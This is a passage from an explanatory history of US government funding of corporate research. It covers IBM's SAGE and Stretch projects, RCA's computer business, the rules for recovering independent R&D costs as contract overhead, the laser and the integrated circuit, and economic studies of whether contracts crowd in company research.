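In an internal analysis in 1954, Robert Crago, who managed SAGE for IBM, and his predecessor wrote that they expected the work to contribute directly to IBM's commercial computers and give the company an advantage over competitors. They warned that a rival with the SAGE contract might push IBM into second place. They also expected the work to reduce what IBM would otherwise have to spend on research and design. This is rare evidence of a contractor planning to replace some of its own research money with public money, though statistics on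 company spending better show how common that was.

The most valuable technology IBM learned for its products was magnetic core memory, which stores each binary digit in a tiny magnetic ring. It was faster and more reliable than the storage tubes in the 701. Forrester's group at MIT had developed it for Whirlwind, and IBM worked out how to make it cheaply. IBM built machines to test the rings and to partly automate threading wires through them, and it learned to produce millions of rings with nearly identical properties.

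According to History of Computer Communications, IBM's engineers were struggling in the summer of 1954 to give the 702, a business computer, enough memory to compete. IBM announced the 704 for scientific work in May of that year and the 705 for business in October, both with core memory. The 704 was two to three times as fast as the 701. IBM already had a separate core memory project for its commercial machines, so SAGE sped up a switch to core memory that would probably have happened anyway.

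SAGE was also the first large network of computers that worked in real time, meaning they processed information fast enough to affect events as they happened. At each site one computer tracked aircraft while an identical one stood by, ready to take over within seconds. IBM later used the same arrangement in commercial systems. The best known was Sabre, an airline reservation system it developed with American Airlines. When a clerk sold a seat, every other clerk had to know immediately, a problem similar to tracking an aircraft from several radar stations.

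The other lasting benefit was trained people. IBM hired several thousand engineers, programmers and maintenance workers for SAGE, and many later worked on its commercial computers. Knowledge from the program also spread to other companies. MIT licensed core memory to IBM, Univac, RCA, General Electric and others, and earned $25 million in royalties on nongovernment sales. A RAND Corporation spin-off that wrote most of SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people in computer systems by 1963, of whom 6,000 had left for other employers.

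The Air Force opened the last SAGE centers in 1963, after missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. IBM benefited commercially from the project whether or not SAGE was still the right defense.

### What Stretch cost IBM

Stretch was an attempt to build the fastest computer that existing technology allowed. IBM wanted it to be 100 times as fast as the 704 and to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. In the early 1950s nobody could make transistors reliable and cheap enough for large computers. IBM expected development to be enormously expensive.

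IBM looked for government partners for its Stretch computer, partly to share the cost and partly because they had difficult problems to test the design against. In 1955 the Livermore laboratory chose a competing proposal from Remington Rand. Los Alamos accepted IBM's $3.5 million proposal in November 1956. The National Security Agency (NSA), which wanted a machine for codebreaking, paid IBM to develop components and then ordered a Stretch system with special attachments.

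IBM knew that the Los Alamos contract would lose money. It expected to spend $15 million on engineering and $4.5 million on building the first machine, $16 million more than the laboratory would pay. Senior managers objected, but Hurd persuaded them by pointing out that Livermore was paying Remington Rand the same price for its machine, so Los Alamos was unlikely to pay much more. He also believed IBM could sell 20 to 30 Stretch computers, which would spread the engineering cost.

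The actual result was worse. By 1959 IBM estimated that developing Stretch would cost $25.4 million. It delivered the first machine to Los Alamos in April 1961 and halved the contract price because many people at IBM thought Stretch had missed its speed target. IBM built only seven more. It lost $40.7 million in total, according to one estimate in the court record. Los Alamos's original price covered about 14 percent of the 1959 development estimate, and the reduced price covered only about 7 percent. The NSA also paid IBM, but how much is unclear.

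Stretch was much more useful to IBM as research than as a product. Stretch's engineers developed standard circuit cards, with transistors and other parts mounted on printed wiring, and automated much of their manufacture. IBM used the cards in its later transistor computers, including the inexpensive 1400 series. The 7090, the first large transistor computer delivered commercially, came even more directly from Stretch. IBM developed it for an Air Force radar warning network and built the first ones mostly from parts it had collected for Stretch. The Air Force received four at the end of 1959, more than a year before Los Alamos received Stretch. American Airlines later used two 7090s to run Sabre, which therefore drew on both SAGE and Stretch.

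Joseph Smagorinsky, who ran a government weather research laboratory, testified that IBM's complaint about losing money on Stretch was "a downright lie" if one counted the benefit to its other machines. That is a customer's opinion, and nobody can say exactly how much of the later profit came from Stretch. But Watson Jr. seems to have changed his mind about the project. In 1966 he publicly apologized to its leader, Stephen Dunwell, for earlier criticism of it.

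### System/360

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. IBM financed it without a government sponsor and calls it a "USD 5 billion gamble." That figure covers factories and equipment as well as research, so it is not comparable with Stretch's development cost, but it is about ten times what IBM earned from SAGE. The money came largely from renting out punched-card machines and earlier computers, a business that by then was profitable enough to support a project of this size.

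System/360 still benefited from the earlier contracts. Stretch had introduced the eight-bit byte, now the standard unit of computer data, and a single way to attach printers, tape drives and other equipment. It also showed that one machine could do scientific and business work equally well, which was the basis for selling one family of computers to all customers.

Federal contracts also paid for about 35 percent of IBM's R&D in 1963, while System/360 was in development. The contracts were for other projects, but they helped support the same laboratories, and contractors could recover some of their own research costs as overhead. It is fair to say that IBM financed System/360 itself, but that does not mean it could have done so without the previous ten years of public money.

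### RCA's government work

RCA founded its central laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey, in March 1941, according to Hagley's *RCA’s Research Organization, 1919-1942*. It had a better start in electronics than IBM did. Its engineers began studying electronic computing in 1935, and during the war they worked on computers for aiming antiaircraft guns. RCA was also one of the country's largest makers of vacuum tubes, and the designers of ENIAC, the Army's wartime electronic computer, consulted it. In 1947 it built Typhoon, a very large analog computer, for the Navy to run simulations.

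There is no reliable percentage for the government-funded share of the RCA laboratory's work. In 1952 RCA reported that a "substantial part" of the laboratory's activity went to classified government projects in fields such as electronic computers, which could mean a fifth or more than half. That description also leaves out the military research done by RCA's product divisions. The sponsorship was similar in kind to IBM's, but this evidence is not enough to establish that it was similar in size.

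RCA did good research on core memory. By 1953 it had developed one that could hold 10,000 bits, and Jan Rajchman, one of its leading engineers, realized that the next step was a memory with millions of cores. Building it would require great advances in manufacturing, a problem the Air Force was about to pay IBM to solve.

RCA's first digital computer, BIZMAC, was an Army project to track spare parts for combat and transport vehicles at depots across the country. RCA delivered the first one in 1956 for $4 million and shipped about six in all, some of them to insurance companies and a department store. Frederic Withington, a computer industry consultant, testified that BIZMAC worked relatively poorly and called it a failure. The project also occupied most of RCA's computer engineers until about 1957, when IBM was already shipping the 704 and 705.

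In the late 1950s the military chose RCA to manage the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a radar network meant to detect a Soviet missile attack. RCA bought IBM 7090s as the network's main computers. It designed some other computers for the network itself, and used an improved version of their circuits in the 3301, a commercial machine it announced in 1963. NASA used modified RCA 110 computers at the launch site for its Saturn rockets.

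RCA's transistor research served both military and commercial customers. Radio Age, the company's magazine, reported that RCA was preparing transistors for mass production and had demonstrated experimental devices in November 1952. RCA already saw that transistors would make computers smaller and more versatile. From 1958 it led the Army's micromodule program, which mounted electronic parts on small, uniform, stackable wafers, but integrated circuits soon made micromodules obsolete.

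RCA's later semiconductor work was more successful. In the 1960s, partly with Air Force money, RCA developed early versions of CMOS, a type of circuit that uses very little power. Nearly all modern computer chips use CMOS, but other companies earned most of the money from it.

### Why RCA did not build a lasting computer business

RCA had no contract like SAGE. The SAGE order for about fifty large, nearly identical computers gave IBM a factory, a trained maintenance force and years of practice in making core memory, while RCA built about six BIZMAC machines. RCA had been a finalist for SAGE and might have learned the same things if MIT had chosen it. But MIT chose IBM largely because IBM already seemed better at production, so the contract probably widened an existing gap between the companies.

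The companies also spent their own money differently. Around 1952, nearly three-quarters of RCA's revenue came from its laboratories and consumer products such as radios, televisions and records, and color television was its great project. In 1951, RCA demonstrated a color picture tube and a broadcasting system whose programs existing sets could receive in black and white, according to Time's *COMMUNICATIONS*. Computers competed with color television for engineers and investment throughout the 1950s and 1960s. Beard, an RCA computer manager, testified that television received more engineering effort than computers in the 1950s. This was a reasonable choice for a television company, and RCA's system became the basis of the American color standard.

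IBM put its own money into the 701, the 650 and most of Stretch, and then into System/360. In 1961 it opened a large research center in New York State under Emanuel Piore, whom it had recruited from the Office of Naval Research. It also rented out its computers on short leases, which made them easier for nervous customers to try. This meant IBM had to pay for each machine long before the rent covered its cost, which its punched-card profits made possible.

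IBM's customers were an advantage too. Haigh (2009), in *Computing the American Way*, writes that historians regard the office-machine industry as by far the most important ancestor of the American computer industry. IBM's salespeople already knew the managers who ran payrolls and kept accounts on punched cards, while most of RCA's customers were buying televisions. But an office-machine business was not enough. Remington Rand also had one, and in the early 1950s it had large government orders and a lead of a year or more in computers. It lost that lead to IBM, partly because its two computer groups, in Philadelphia and Minnesota, feuded with each other and with head office.

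RCA's own mistakes did further damage. In 1960 it announced the 601, a very fast computer for business and scientific work. To speed up the processor, engineers used so much coaxial cable that workers could not reach some of the connections on the back of the machine. The 601 also cost far more to build than RCA had estimated. RCA stopped selling it in 1962 after making about five. McCollister, another RCA computer manager, testified that the failure set the computer business back three or four years and badly hurt the company's reputation.

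At about the same time, RCA stopped developing its own printers and card readers to save money. The equipment it bought from other companies was often unreliable, so it resumed development in 1962, after losing much of its engineering experience. A smaller computer, the 301, sold well, but customers who outgrew it had no larger RCA machine to move to until the 3301 appeared. Beard and McCollister gave these accounts as witnesses in a case where RCA's failures helped IBM's defense. Still, both had worked on the machines and had little reason to exaggerate their own side's mistakes.

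RCA never caught up with IBM. It made its next family of computers, the Spectra 70, compatible with System/360 in the hope of attracting IBM's customers. It gave up on computers in 1971 and then sold the business to Sperry Rand, Remington Rand's successor. Its military business lasted much longer. According to RCA's own history, which runs to 1984, the Navy's Aegis ship defense system was the largest government program the company ever had.

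## How did companies pay for research the military had not ordered?

Bell Labs could use telephone revenue to pay for research the Army had not ordered, and IBM had the income from its punched-card machines. Companies that depended mainly on defense work could charge part of the cost to their government contracts as overhead, or spend their own money in the hope of winning orders later.

### How a company's own research becomes overhead

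A company does independent research and development (IRAD) when, for example, its engineers work on a lighter antenna before any customer has asked for one. Commercial companies do this routinely and recover the cost in the price of their products. Under a cost-reimbursement contract there is no market price to raise, so the government accepts part of the research cost as a normal expense of staying in business. *Contractors' Independent Research And Development Program*, a 1975 study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, explains how the system worked.

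The company adds up what it spent on its own research projects during the year, including engineers' pay and a share of laboratory costs. It then spreads the total over all of its business, government and commercial, usually in the same way as head-office expenses. Each cost-reimbursement contract therefore includes a small charge for research that may be unrelated to it. The company bills an estimated rate during the year, and government auditors later correct it to match actual spending.

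Suppose a company spends $100 million on IRAD in a year when its other work costs $2 billion. Of that work, $800 million is for cost-reimbursement contracts with the Defense Department, and the rest is for fixed-price commercial sales. Spreading the $100 million over the $2 billion adds 5 percent to the cost of all the work, so the department pays $40 million toward research it did not order. The other $60 million is added to the cost of the commercial sales, and the company recovers it only if customers pay high enough prices.

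The department would pay less if it had set a ceiling on the research it would accept, or if very little of the research had a military use:

| Rule | Research accepted as overhead | Defense Department pays | Company covers from other income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | $100 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Ceiling of $80 million | $80 million | $32 million | $68 million |
| Ceiling of $80 million, and only $30 million of research with a possible military use | $80 million | $30 million | $70 million |

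A ceiling also changes what an additional project costs the company. The company in this example pays 60 cents of each extra dollar of research below the ceiling and the whole dollar above it. Large contractors usually spent more than their negotiated ceilings, so they paid the full cost of their last few projects.

In 1973 major defense contractors spent $1,052 million on independent research and development (IRAD). The government accepted $809 million of this as overhead, and the Defense Department's share was $441 million. That share was 42 percent of what the companies spent, although the department accounted for 61 percent of their sales.

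These amounts exclude the cost of preparing bids and proposals, which companies recovered in a similar way. Including that cost raises the department's 1973 payment to $787 million, and critics often quoted such combined totals as if they were all research. The two costs were hard to separate because the same engineers often did both kinds of work. Before 1971 the government generally limited only IRAD, which gave contractors a reason to describe research as bid preparation.

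### The limits before and after 1970

The armed services' first cost rules, published in 1949, let companies charge general research to a contract only if the contract specifically allowed it. Many defense contractors negotiated that permission and recovered all of their costs. New rules in 1959 introduced the term "independent research and development" and generally let companies charge independent research to contracts, provided they spread the cost over all their business. Companies could charge development only if it related to product lines the government was already buying. Contracting officers could negotiate a ceiling in advance, but no law required them to.

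The Defense Department's payments for independent research and development (IRAD) and bidding together rose from $325 million in 1963 to $609 million in 1968. Congress responded by temporarily limiting payments to 93 percent of the amount planned for fiscal year 1970. In October 1970 it replaced this limit with lasting conditions, under which the department could pay only for work with a "potential relationship to a military function or operation." The Mansfield Amendment had already imposed a relevance test on research the department funded directly.

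Any company that had received more than $2 million a year from the department for these costs now had to negotiate a ceiling in advance and submit a research plan for government specialists to review. Smaller companies usually had a ceiling based on their past costs and sales.

GAO found that the relevance test had no effect on what the department paid. The department's mission was so broad that reviewers could connect almost any contractor's project with it. Also, with an $80 million ceiling, the department would pay the company in the example $32 million, so $68 million of its $100 million in research could have no military use without reducing the payment. The test may still have influenced which research companies chose. NASA, which had no such test, believed that contractors were slanting their research toward military subjects to be sure of getting paid.

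The technical reviews were also cursory. In 1973 the Air Force spent an estimated 24.5 staff years on more than 11,000 project evaluations, or about half a working day on each. At one Navy office, evaluators rated themselves minimally qualified in 15 percent of 1,526 evaluations. GAO could not tell from the negotiators' files whether the reviews had changed any company's ceiling.

### The argument over control

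In 1973 Senator William Proxmire proposed halving the money for IRAD and bidding. He withdrew the proposal in exchange for the GAO investigation. Critics like Proxmire saw IRAD as a subsidy without control. Congress did not vote on it as a separate budget item, and a contractor could add or drop projects during the year without asking the Defense Department. The department also did not require a license to inventions from IRAD, even when it had paid much of the cost. The lack of a required license mattered less in practice, because companies applied for patents on fewer than 10 percent of projects and the government could nearly always use the inventions for free.

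Some of the department's own evaluators had a different objection. They thought that companies would pay for many of these projects anyway because the projects looked profitable, and that public money should go to research the government wanted but companies would not fund.

The department replied that independence was the purpose of the program. Its director of research and engineering argued that replacing IRAD with ordered research assumed that the government could identify every essential need and choose the best technical path. NASA warned that direct funding would turn the work into "directed research and development." It also pointed out that companies paying for research out of profits would cut it in bad years, when they probably needed it most. Under IRAD, a company could stop a failing project or expand a promising one without waiting for a contract change.

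This is a good argument for letting companies choose the projects, but it does not settle how much the government should pay for them. GAO said it could not determine whether the benefits were worth the cost. It asked Congress to decide what the support was for, how large it should be and how much control should come with it. GAO also sent 14 alternatives, including direct grants and automatic formulas, to people who had worked with the program in government, industry and universities. They disagreed about much else but generally thought none of the alternatives was enough of an improvement to justify a change.

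Contractors used most of their freedom to pursue research that could help them win future sales. GAO examined more than 400 projects, worth over $60 million, at four companies and found that about 80 percent related to an existing product, a new product or a known customer need. The other 20 percent covered basic research, new concepts and other work that might lead to business. Four companies are a small sample, and GAO chose them partly because it had capable staff nearby, but the result fits contractors' incentive to study what they hope to sell to the military.

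The best evidence that IRAD produced useful research comes from Project Hindsight, a Defense Department study that traced 698 technical advances behind 20 weapon systems. IRAD originally funded 40 of the advances, or 5.7 percent, but accounted for only slightly more than 2 percent of the total cost. The study counted only research that had succeeded, so it gives little indication of how much IRAD money went to failures.

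Defense officials also credited IRAD with inventions including the Huey Cobra helicopter and the phased-array radar antenna. Phased-array radar had several sponsors, as Bell's missile defense work shows, so IRAD deserves only part of the credit.

### The rule today

Congress rewrote the law in 1991 and again in 2016, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Other Allowable Cost Provisions*. The 1991 version ended the negotiated ceilings after a transition period. The general federal rule, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2026), now lets a company charge IRAD to its contracts as an indirect cost if the amount is reasonable and the contracts bear only their proper share. Bloomberg Law's *FAR Rewrite Upends R&D Rules, Keeps Most Tax and Cost Provisions* (2025) reports that the government shortened its purchasing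 rules considerably in 2025 but kept most of the cost provisions.

The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31* (2026), which took effect on February 1, 2026, adds further conditions. Contractors that charge more than $11 million a year in IRAD and bidding costs to the contracts it covers must report their projects to a department database. The department then pays the lower of two amounts, its normal share of a contractor's IRAD costs or the amount that the contractor's chief executive determines will advance the department's future technology.

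In the example, a chief executive who put that amount at $25 million would reduce the payment from $40 million to $25 million. Government specialists judged military relevance under the 1970 law, but the company's chief executive now does. A Department of Defense (2016) rule required contractors to discuss new projects with the department's technical staff before spending money on them. The 2026 rule has no such requirement.

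The government still makes no IRAD payment on fixed-price commercial sales. A company can allow for research when it prices a fixed-price government contract, but if competition pushes the price down, the company absorbs the difference. The Pentagon's conditions on IRAD apply to fixed-price contracts only if those contracts include cost incentives.

Other transaction agreements don't provide automatic recovery either, because the federal cost rules apply to contracts, while the agency and the company negotiate the payment under these agreements. But if a company contributes its own money to a joint research project under certain other transaction agreements, it can count that contribution as IRAD and charge a share of it to its cost-reimbursement contracts, provided it already has some.

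Two recent changes will probably make IRAD less important. On April 30, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to use fixed-price contracts by default, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*. The order still treats cost-reimbursement contracts as appropriate in some cases, including research, as Fuentes, Roth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fixed Price, First Choice*.

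The annual defense act for 2026 also exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from the federal cost rules when they sell to the Defense Department. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, these are companies that have not worked in the past year under a contract subject to the government's full cost accounting standards. The exemption took effect immediately, but McCarter & English's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) found that most contracting officers still did not know about it five months later.

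The exemption saves these companies a great deal of accounting, but the rule allowing IRAD as overhead no longer applies to their sales. A frontier AI developer that sells mainly to commercial customers at fixed prices would therefore recover little or nothing through IRAD, however much research it did. Companies with the exemption can still ask for a price high enough to pay for research.

### The laser

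A company could also pay for research itself because it expected the military to buy the result. *Buyers of First Resort* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2022) uses the laser to introduce its study of guaranteed demand. The Air Force's research office, the Army Signal Corps and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) all funded teams competing to build the first laser. Technical Research Group, a small Long Island company with one of these teams, asked ARPA for $300,000 and received about $1 million. Because of ARPA's interest, the project became secret, and Gordon Gould, the physicist who had proposed it, could not get a security clearance to work on it.

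Hughes, a military contractor, spent about $50,000 of its own money on the project that produced the first working laser. Theodore Maiman demonstrated the laser at Hughes Research Laboratories in California on May 16, 1960, using a rod of synthetic ruby. He had earlier improved a ruby maser, the laser's microwave forerunner, under an Army Signal Corps contract, and that work helped lead to the laser. Hughes may also have recovered part of the $50,000 as overhead on its military contracts, in which case the government paid for some of a project it had not chosen.

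Commercial demand for lasers took much longer to develop. Throughout the 1960s, government agencies bought lasers for measurement and communication. These purchases gave company laboratories the money and practice to improve them. The Defense Department still accounted for 63.4 percent of the laser market in 1969. When the growth of military purchases slowed in the early 1970s, companies turned to civilian uses from which they expected a quick return. By the 1980s, lasers were in supermarket scanners and optical disc players.

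In an earlier version of the study, *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, Belenzon and Cioaca (2021) argue that government buyers could not have filled this gap under the purchasing policies of the 1990s, which favored products that had already succeeded commercially. That seems right for the 1960s, when few other customers wanted lasers. It is less clear that the prospect of military orders caused the invention. Bell Labs, for instance, had its own good reason to want a laser, since a beam of light could in principle carry far more telephone calls than a radio signal. The 1969 market share shows who was buying lasers nine years after the demonstration, so it is better evidence of how the industry survived than of why Hughes entered the race.

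### The integrated circuit

In the 1950s the armed services needed smaller and more reliable electronics, and each sponsored a different solution. The Army had the micromodule program, which RCA led. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics," an attempt to make a single piece of crystal do the job of a whole circuit without reproducing the separate parts. In 1959 it gave Westinghouse a research contract worth about $2 million to pursue the idea.

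Neither program produced the design that the industry adopted. When Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments in 1958, the company was hoping to work on micromodules, but he thought the Army's approach was wrong and looked for an alternative. He used mostly the company's own money to show that his idea, the integrated circuit, worked. The Air Force then gave the company a contract to develop it in 1959.

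Fairchild Semiconductor, a young company in California, also used its own money to develop a version of the circuit that was easier to manufacture. Robert Noyce, who designed it, generally avoided military research contracts because he wanted Fairchild to choose its own projects. But Fairchild had military customers, and the circuit depended on a method of protecting transistor surfaces that the company had developed while trying to meet the reliability standards for the Minuteman missile.

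Integrated circuits were expensive at first, and civilian customers had little reason to buy them, but missile and spacecraft designers would pay much more to save weight. In 1962 the MIT laboratory designing the Apollo guidance computer chose Fairchild's circuit, and by a common estimate Apollo took about 60 percent of American production the following year. Around the same time, the Air Force chose integrated circuits for an improved Minuteman. Each missile's guidance computer used roughly 2,000 of them, and suppliers included Texas Instruments and Westinghouse. These orders gave manufacturers steady production runs on which to improve their methods.

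Mowery gives the size of the American market and the government's share of it. Multiplying the two shows that government purchases kept growing long after commercial customers had become the majority:

| Year | Total U.S. shipments | Government share | Government purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $4 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 55% | $43 million |
| 1969 | $413 million | 36% | $149 million |
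| 1974 | $1,204 million | 20% | $241 million |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | 10% | $208 million |

The military would order circuits from companies with little or no record as military suppliers, which European defense ministries seldom did. It also required a second American company to be able to make the same part in case the first ran into trouble, so competitors had to share designs and some of their manufacturing knowledge.

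Buying worked better than ordering research in this case partly because the military could wait to see which design succeeded. It did not have to know in 1958 that Kilby's design would prove better than the Army's. Texas Instruments and Fairchild took the risk of choosing a design, hoping for commercial sales as well as military orders.

The military's influence faded as its share of the market shrank. By the 1970s, circuits built to military specifications were often less advanced than commercial ones. In 1980 the Defense Department started a research program to catch up, budgeted at slightly more than $200 million over six years. It lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives. Mowery attributes the failure to the government's limited influence over an industry that by then made most of its money from commercial customers.

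## Did contract money add to companies' own research or replace it?

IBM's managers expected the SAGE contract to replace some of the company's own research spending, an effect economists call crowding out. They call the opposite effect crowding in, when public money, or the prospect of it, leads a company to spend more of its own. Texas Instruments, for example, put its own money into the integrated circuit partly in the hope of military orders.

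Additionality measures both. It is the increase in total research per dollar of public money:

additionality = (public money + company spending after − company spending before) ÷ public money

Suppose a company spends $50 million a year of its own money on research and then receives a $10 million research contract:

| Company's own spending after the contract | Increase in total research | Additionality | Meaning |
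|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $0 | 0 | The contract replaced an equal amount of company money |
| $45 million | $5 million | 0.5 | Partial crowding out |
| $50 million | $10 million | 1 | The public got the research it paid for and no more |
| $55 million | $15 million | 1.5 | Crowding in |

"Before" in the formula means what the company would have spent without the contract. If business was good and the company was going to raise its budget to $55 million anyway, the additionality in the last row is 1, not 1.5. Nobody can observe what a company would have spent, so every study has to estimate it.

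### Why simple comparisons mislead

Companies with research contracts do far more research of their own than other companies. *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, a doctoral dissertation (Cioaca 2025), reports that in a sample of listed American companies, research contractors spent an average of $265 million a year on R&D, while the others spent $33 million. The contractors were also much larger, with average sales of $6 billion, compared with less than $1 billion for the others. Agencies choose companies that already have good laboratories, so the difference in R&D spending is not evidence that contracts cause research.

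Following the same company over time accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as size, but not for events that affect both contracts and research. A breakthrough in chip design might lead both the Air Force and a chip company to spend more, which would make contracts seem to increase company research more than they do. Agencies also sometimes give contracts to struggling suppliers to keep them in business. If those suppliers are cutting research at the time, the contracts will seem to have caused the cuts.

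Economists therefore look for changes in contract money that have nothing to do with a company's own prospects. For example, a political bargain may lead Congress to give an agency more money than the president requested. Companies in the industries that supply that agency then tend to win more contracts, whatever is happening in their laboratories. Economists can check whether those companies also spend more of their own money on research.

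### Evidence from American contracts, 1980–2015

Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to listed American companies. The 4,520 companies in the sample all had at least one patent, and in 2015 they accounted for up to 89 percent of the R&D that American businesses funded. More than half held a federal contract at some point, but only 22 percent held a research contract. The dissertation describes the same work at greater length.

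The two economists used several sources of variation in contract money: the value of research contracts going to the rest of a company's industry, the research budgets of the agencies that buy from that industry, and the gap between what the president requested for those agencies and what Congress gave them. They also used changes in the government's purchases of particular kinds of research, weighted by what each company had sold in its first years as a contractor.

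Using the industry measure, Cioaca estimates that an additional $10 million in research contracts led the average company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on R&D, an additionality of about 1.5. The two measures based on agency budgets gave almost the same answer. But the true increase in company spending could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.3 million to $9.4 million.

Most of this effect appears only after the correction for outside events. Without that correction, following companies over time gives an increase of about $0.4 million per $10 million. The correction is reasonable if agencies tend to support companies in difficulty, but it also assumes that money for an industry affects a company's research only through the company's own contracts. That assumption may not hold, because when the Pentagon spends heavily on an industry, a company that has not yet won a contract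 may do more research to keep up with its rivals or prepare for future competitions.

The $5.3 million is also converted from an estimate that 10 percent more contract money raises a company's own R&D by about 0.6 percent. The dollar amount applies to a company that spends roughly $9 on its own research for each dollar of contracts. If a company's own research were a hundred times its contracts, the same percentage would imply more than $6 of new research per additional contract dollar, which is hard to believe.

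The government may also have repaid some of the $5.3 million as overhead. If it repaid 40 percent, the public would have paid $12.1 million in all for $15.3 million of research, and additionality would be about 1.3.

### More papers, but no more patents

The same $10 million raised the number of scientific papers by company employees by about 3 percent. It raised the number of renowned scientists on the payroll, meaning those listed in the directory *American Men & Women of Science*, by 12 percent. The estimate for papers is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the estimate for scientists is clearly significant. At the average company, it took about $23 million of contracts to produce one additional paper, although the agency was rarely trying to buy papers.

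Patents did not rise, and some estimates that give more weight to frequently cited patents show a small fall. Belenzon and Cioaca interpret this to mean that companies add their own money to scientific research but may let contracts pay for development they would otherwise have funded. Patents may also have failed to rise because a company with a sure customer has less need for them to keep out rivals, or because it may prefer to keep its methods secret before bidding on a production contract.

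The end of the Cold War provided a separate test because it shifted government purchasing for reasons unrelated to progress in any company's laboratory. Between 1988 and 1992 the Defense Department's purchases fell by 38 percent after inflation, while those of the Department of Health and Human Services nearly tripled. Cioaca examined 26 industries where research contracts rose sharply in the early 1990s but total sales changed only moderately. She compared 111 companies that had held research contracts in the early 1980s with 1,284 that had not.

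The former contractors published more papers and employed more renowned scientists, but again their patents did not increase. Their total R&D spending did not rise either, which conflicts with the $5.3 million estimate. Cioaca suggests that companies may have moved money from development to science without changing the total. If so, additionality for all research would be about 1, and the contracts would have changed the kind of research companies did. The evidence that contracts did not replace company research is therefore stronger than the evidence that they added 50 cents on the dollar.

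### Why a company would add its own money

Belenzon and Cioaca attribute crowding in to guaranteed demand, meaning the prospect of uncontested production orders. In their model, two companies compete to produce the best prototype. Each decides how much to spend on research, and its chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. The government can judge the finished prototypes but can't see how much effort went into them, so it can't pay for effort directly.

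Suppose winning is worth $40 million and each company spends $10 million. Each then has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of $10 million. If one company raised its spending to $15 million, its chance would rise to 60 percent. That would add $4 million to its expected winnings but cost $5 million, so the increase would not be worthwhile.

If the winner also receives a production order that adds $20 million to its profit, the same $5 million of research now adds $6 million to the company's expected winnings and is worth spending. The rival makes the same calculation, and both end up spending $15 million. In this model each company always spends a quarter of what winning is worth.

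Whether the order adds anything to profit depends on whether the company can manufacture. Imagine that two outside manufacturers could make the product, each at a cost that might fall anywhere between $40 million and $160 million. The cheaper one wins an auction and receives the other's price, which averages $120 million. A research company without a factory has to pay that price to a subcontractor, so it gains nothing by holding the order. A company with a factory can enter the auction as a third bidder, which lowers the average price to $100 million, and it keeps the difference. (The model assumes that any profit from the manufacturing itself only covers the cost of preparing to bid.)

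| | Winner cannot manufacture | Winner can manufacture, same total payment | Winner can manufacture, lower total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays for research and production | $160 million | $160 million | $140 million |
| Average cost of production to the winner | $120 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| What winning is worth | $40 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| Research spending by each company | $10 million | $15 million | $10 million |

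In the last column the government saves $20 million and gets the same research. Belenzon and Cioaca expect a well-run agency to do this, so crowding in may lower the government's bill instead of increasing research. The saving depends on the losing company staying out of the production auction.

A dispute over NASA's moon lander illustrates the incentive. In April 2021 NASA gave SpaceX a $2.9 billion contract to continue developing the lander and left out two other companies that had worked on early designs. One of them, Blue Origin, offered that July to put in up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond to the offer, but in 2023 it gave Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

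Agencies do not promise later production contracts in their research contracts, so the evidence for such a promise is indirect. About 81 percent of companies that won a research contract later received at least one production contract without competition, compared with 35 percent of those that never won one. Large companies, however, would probably win more of both kinds of contract anyway.

Comparing sponsors gives more convincing evidence. The Army, Navy and Air Force each awarded at least half of their production money without competition, and their research contracts increased the number of papers companies published. DARPA (formerly ARPA) buys very little equipment and awarded only 0.2 percent of its production money without competition. Its research contracts had no such effect on papers. Papers also increased at large companies but not at small ones, which usually have no factory that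 needs production orders.

Contracts had the greatest effect on research with little commercial reward. Rivals' patents cited the additional papers, but the company's own patents did not. Companies normally have little reason to pay for knowledge that mostly helps their competitors, but the prospect of a government order seems to have given them a reason to do so.

### Separating research from production

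Noncompetitive production contracts fell from 57 percent of federal contract dollars in 1980 to 34 percent in 2020. Starting in the 1980s, Congress pressed agencies to hold more competitions for contracts, and a 1994 law required them to buy commercial products where they could. Companies that publish no scientific research received 6 percent of contract dollars in 1980 and 42 percent in 2015. The link between a company's scientific record and the value of its contracts also weakened.

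Belenzon and Cioaca conclude that crowding in weakened as agencies separated research from production. This follows from their model, and the contract figures are consistent with it. But those figures mainly show that the incentive became rarer. They are weaker evidence of how much research companies stopped doing as a result, because commercial markets for technology were growing over the same decades.

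The separation may also have made research harder to use. Cioaca points to canceled or reduced commitments on existing contracts, which rose from 3 percent of contract dollars in 2001 to 5 percent in 2020. This is a rough measure of failure, because agencies also cancel commitments for routine reasons, such as closing a finished contract that cost less than planned. Competition has benefits too, including lower prices and a better chance for new companies.

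### What a research contract is worth to investors

If research contracts carry an unwritten promise of orders, investors should value them at more than the money they bring in. *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) tests this with share prices. Since 1984 federal agencies have had to announce contracts above a certain size, initially $3 million, late in the afternoon on the day of the award, so the paper looks at how a company's shares moved on the next trading day.

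Arora and colleagues estimate that the average research contract added 19 times its maximum potential revenue to the company's value, but the gains varied widely. In Cioaca's version of the study, which covers 239 companies, the median contract was worth about 5.9 times its potential revenue to a larger company and 0.8 times to a smaller one. At the 95th percentile, a contract was worth almost 77 times its potential revenue. Few companies received even one contract in the most valuable quarter. Arora and colleagues put the share at 7.5 percent, and Cioaca puts it at 18 percent.

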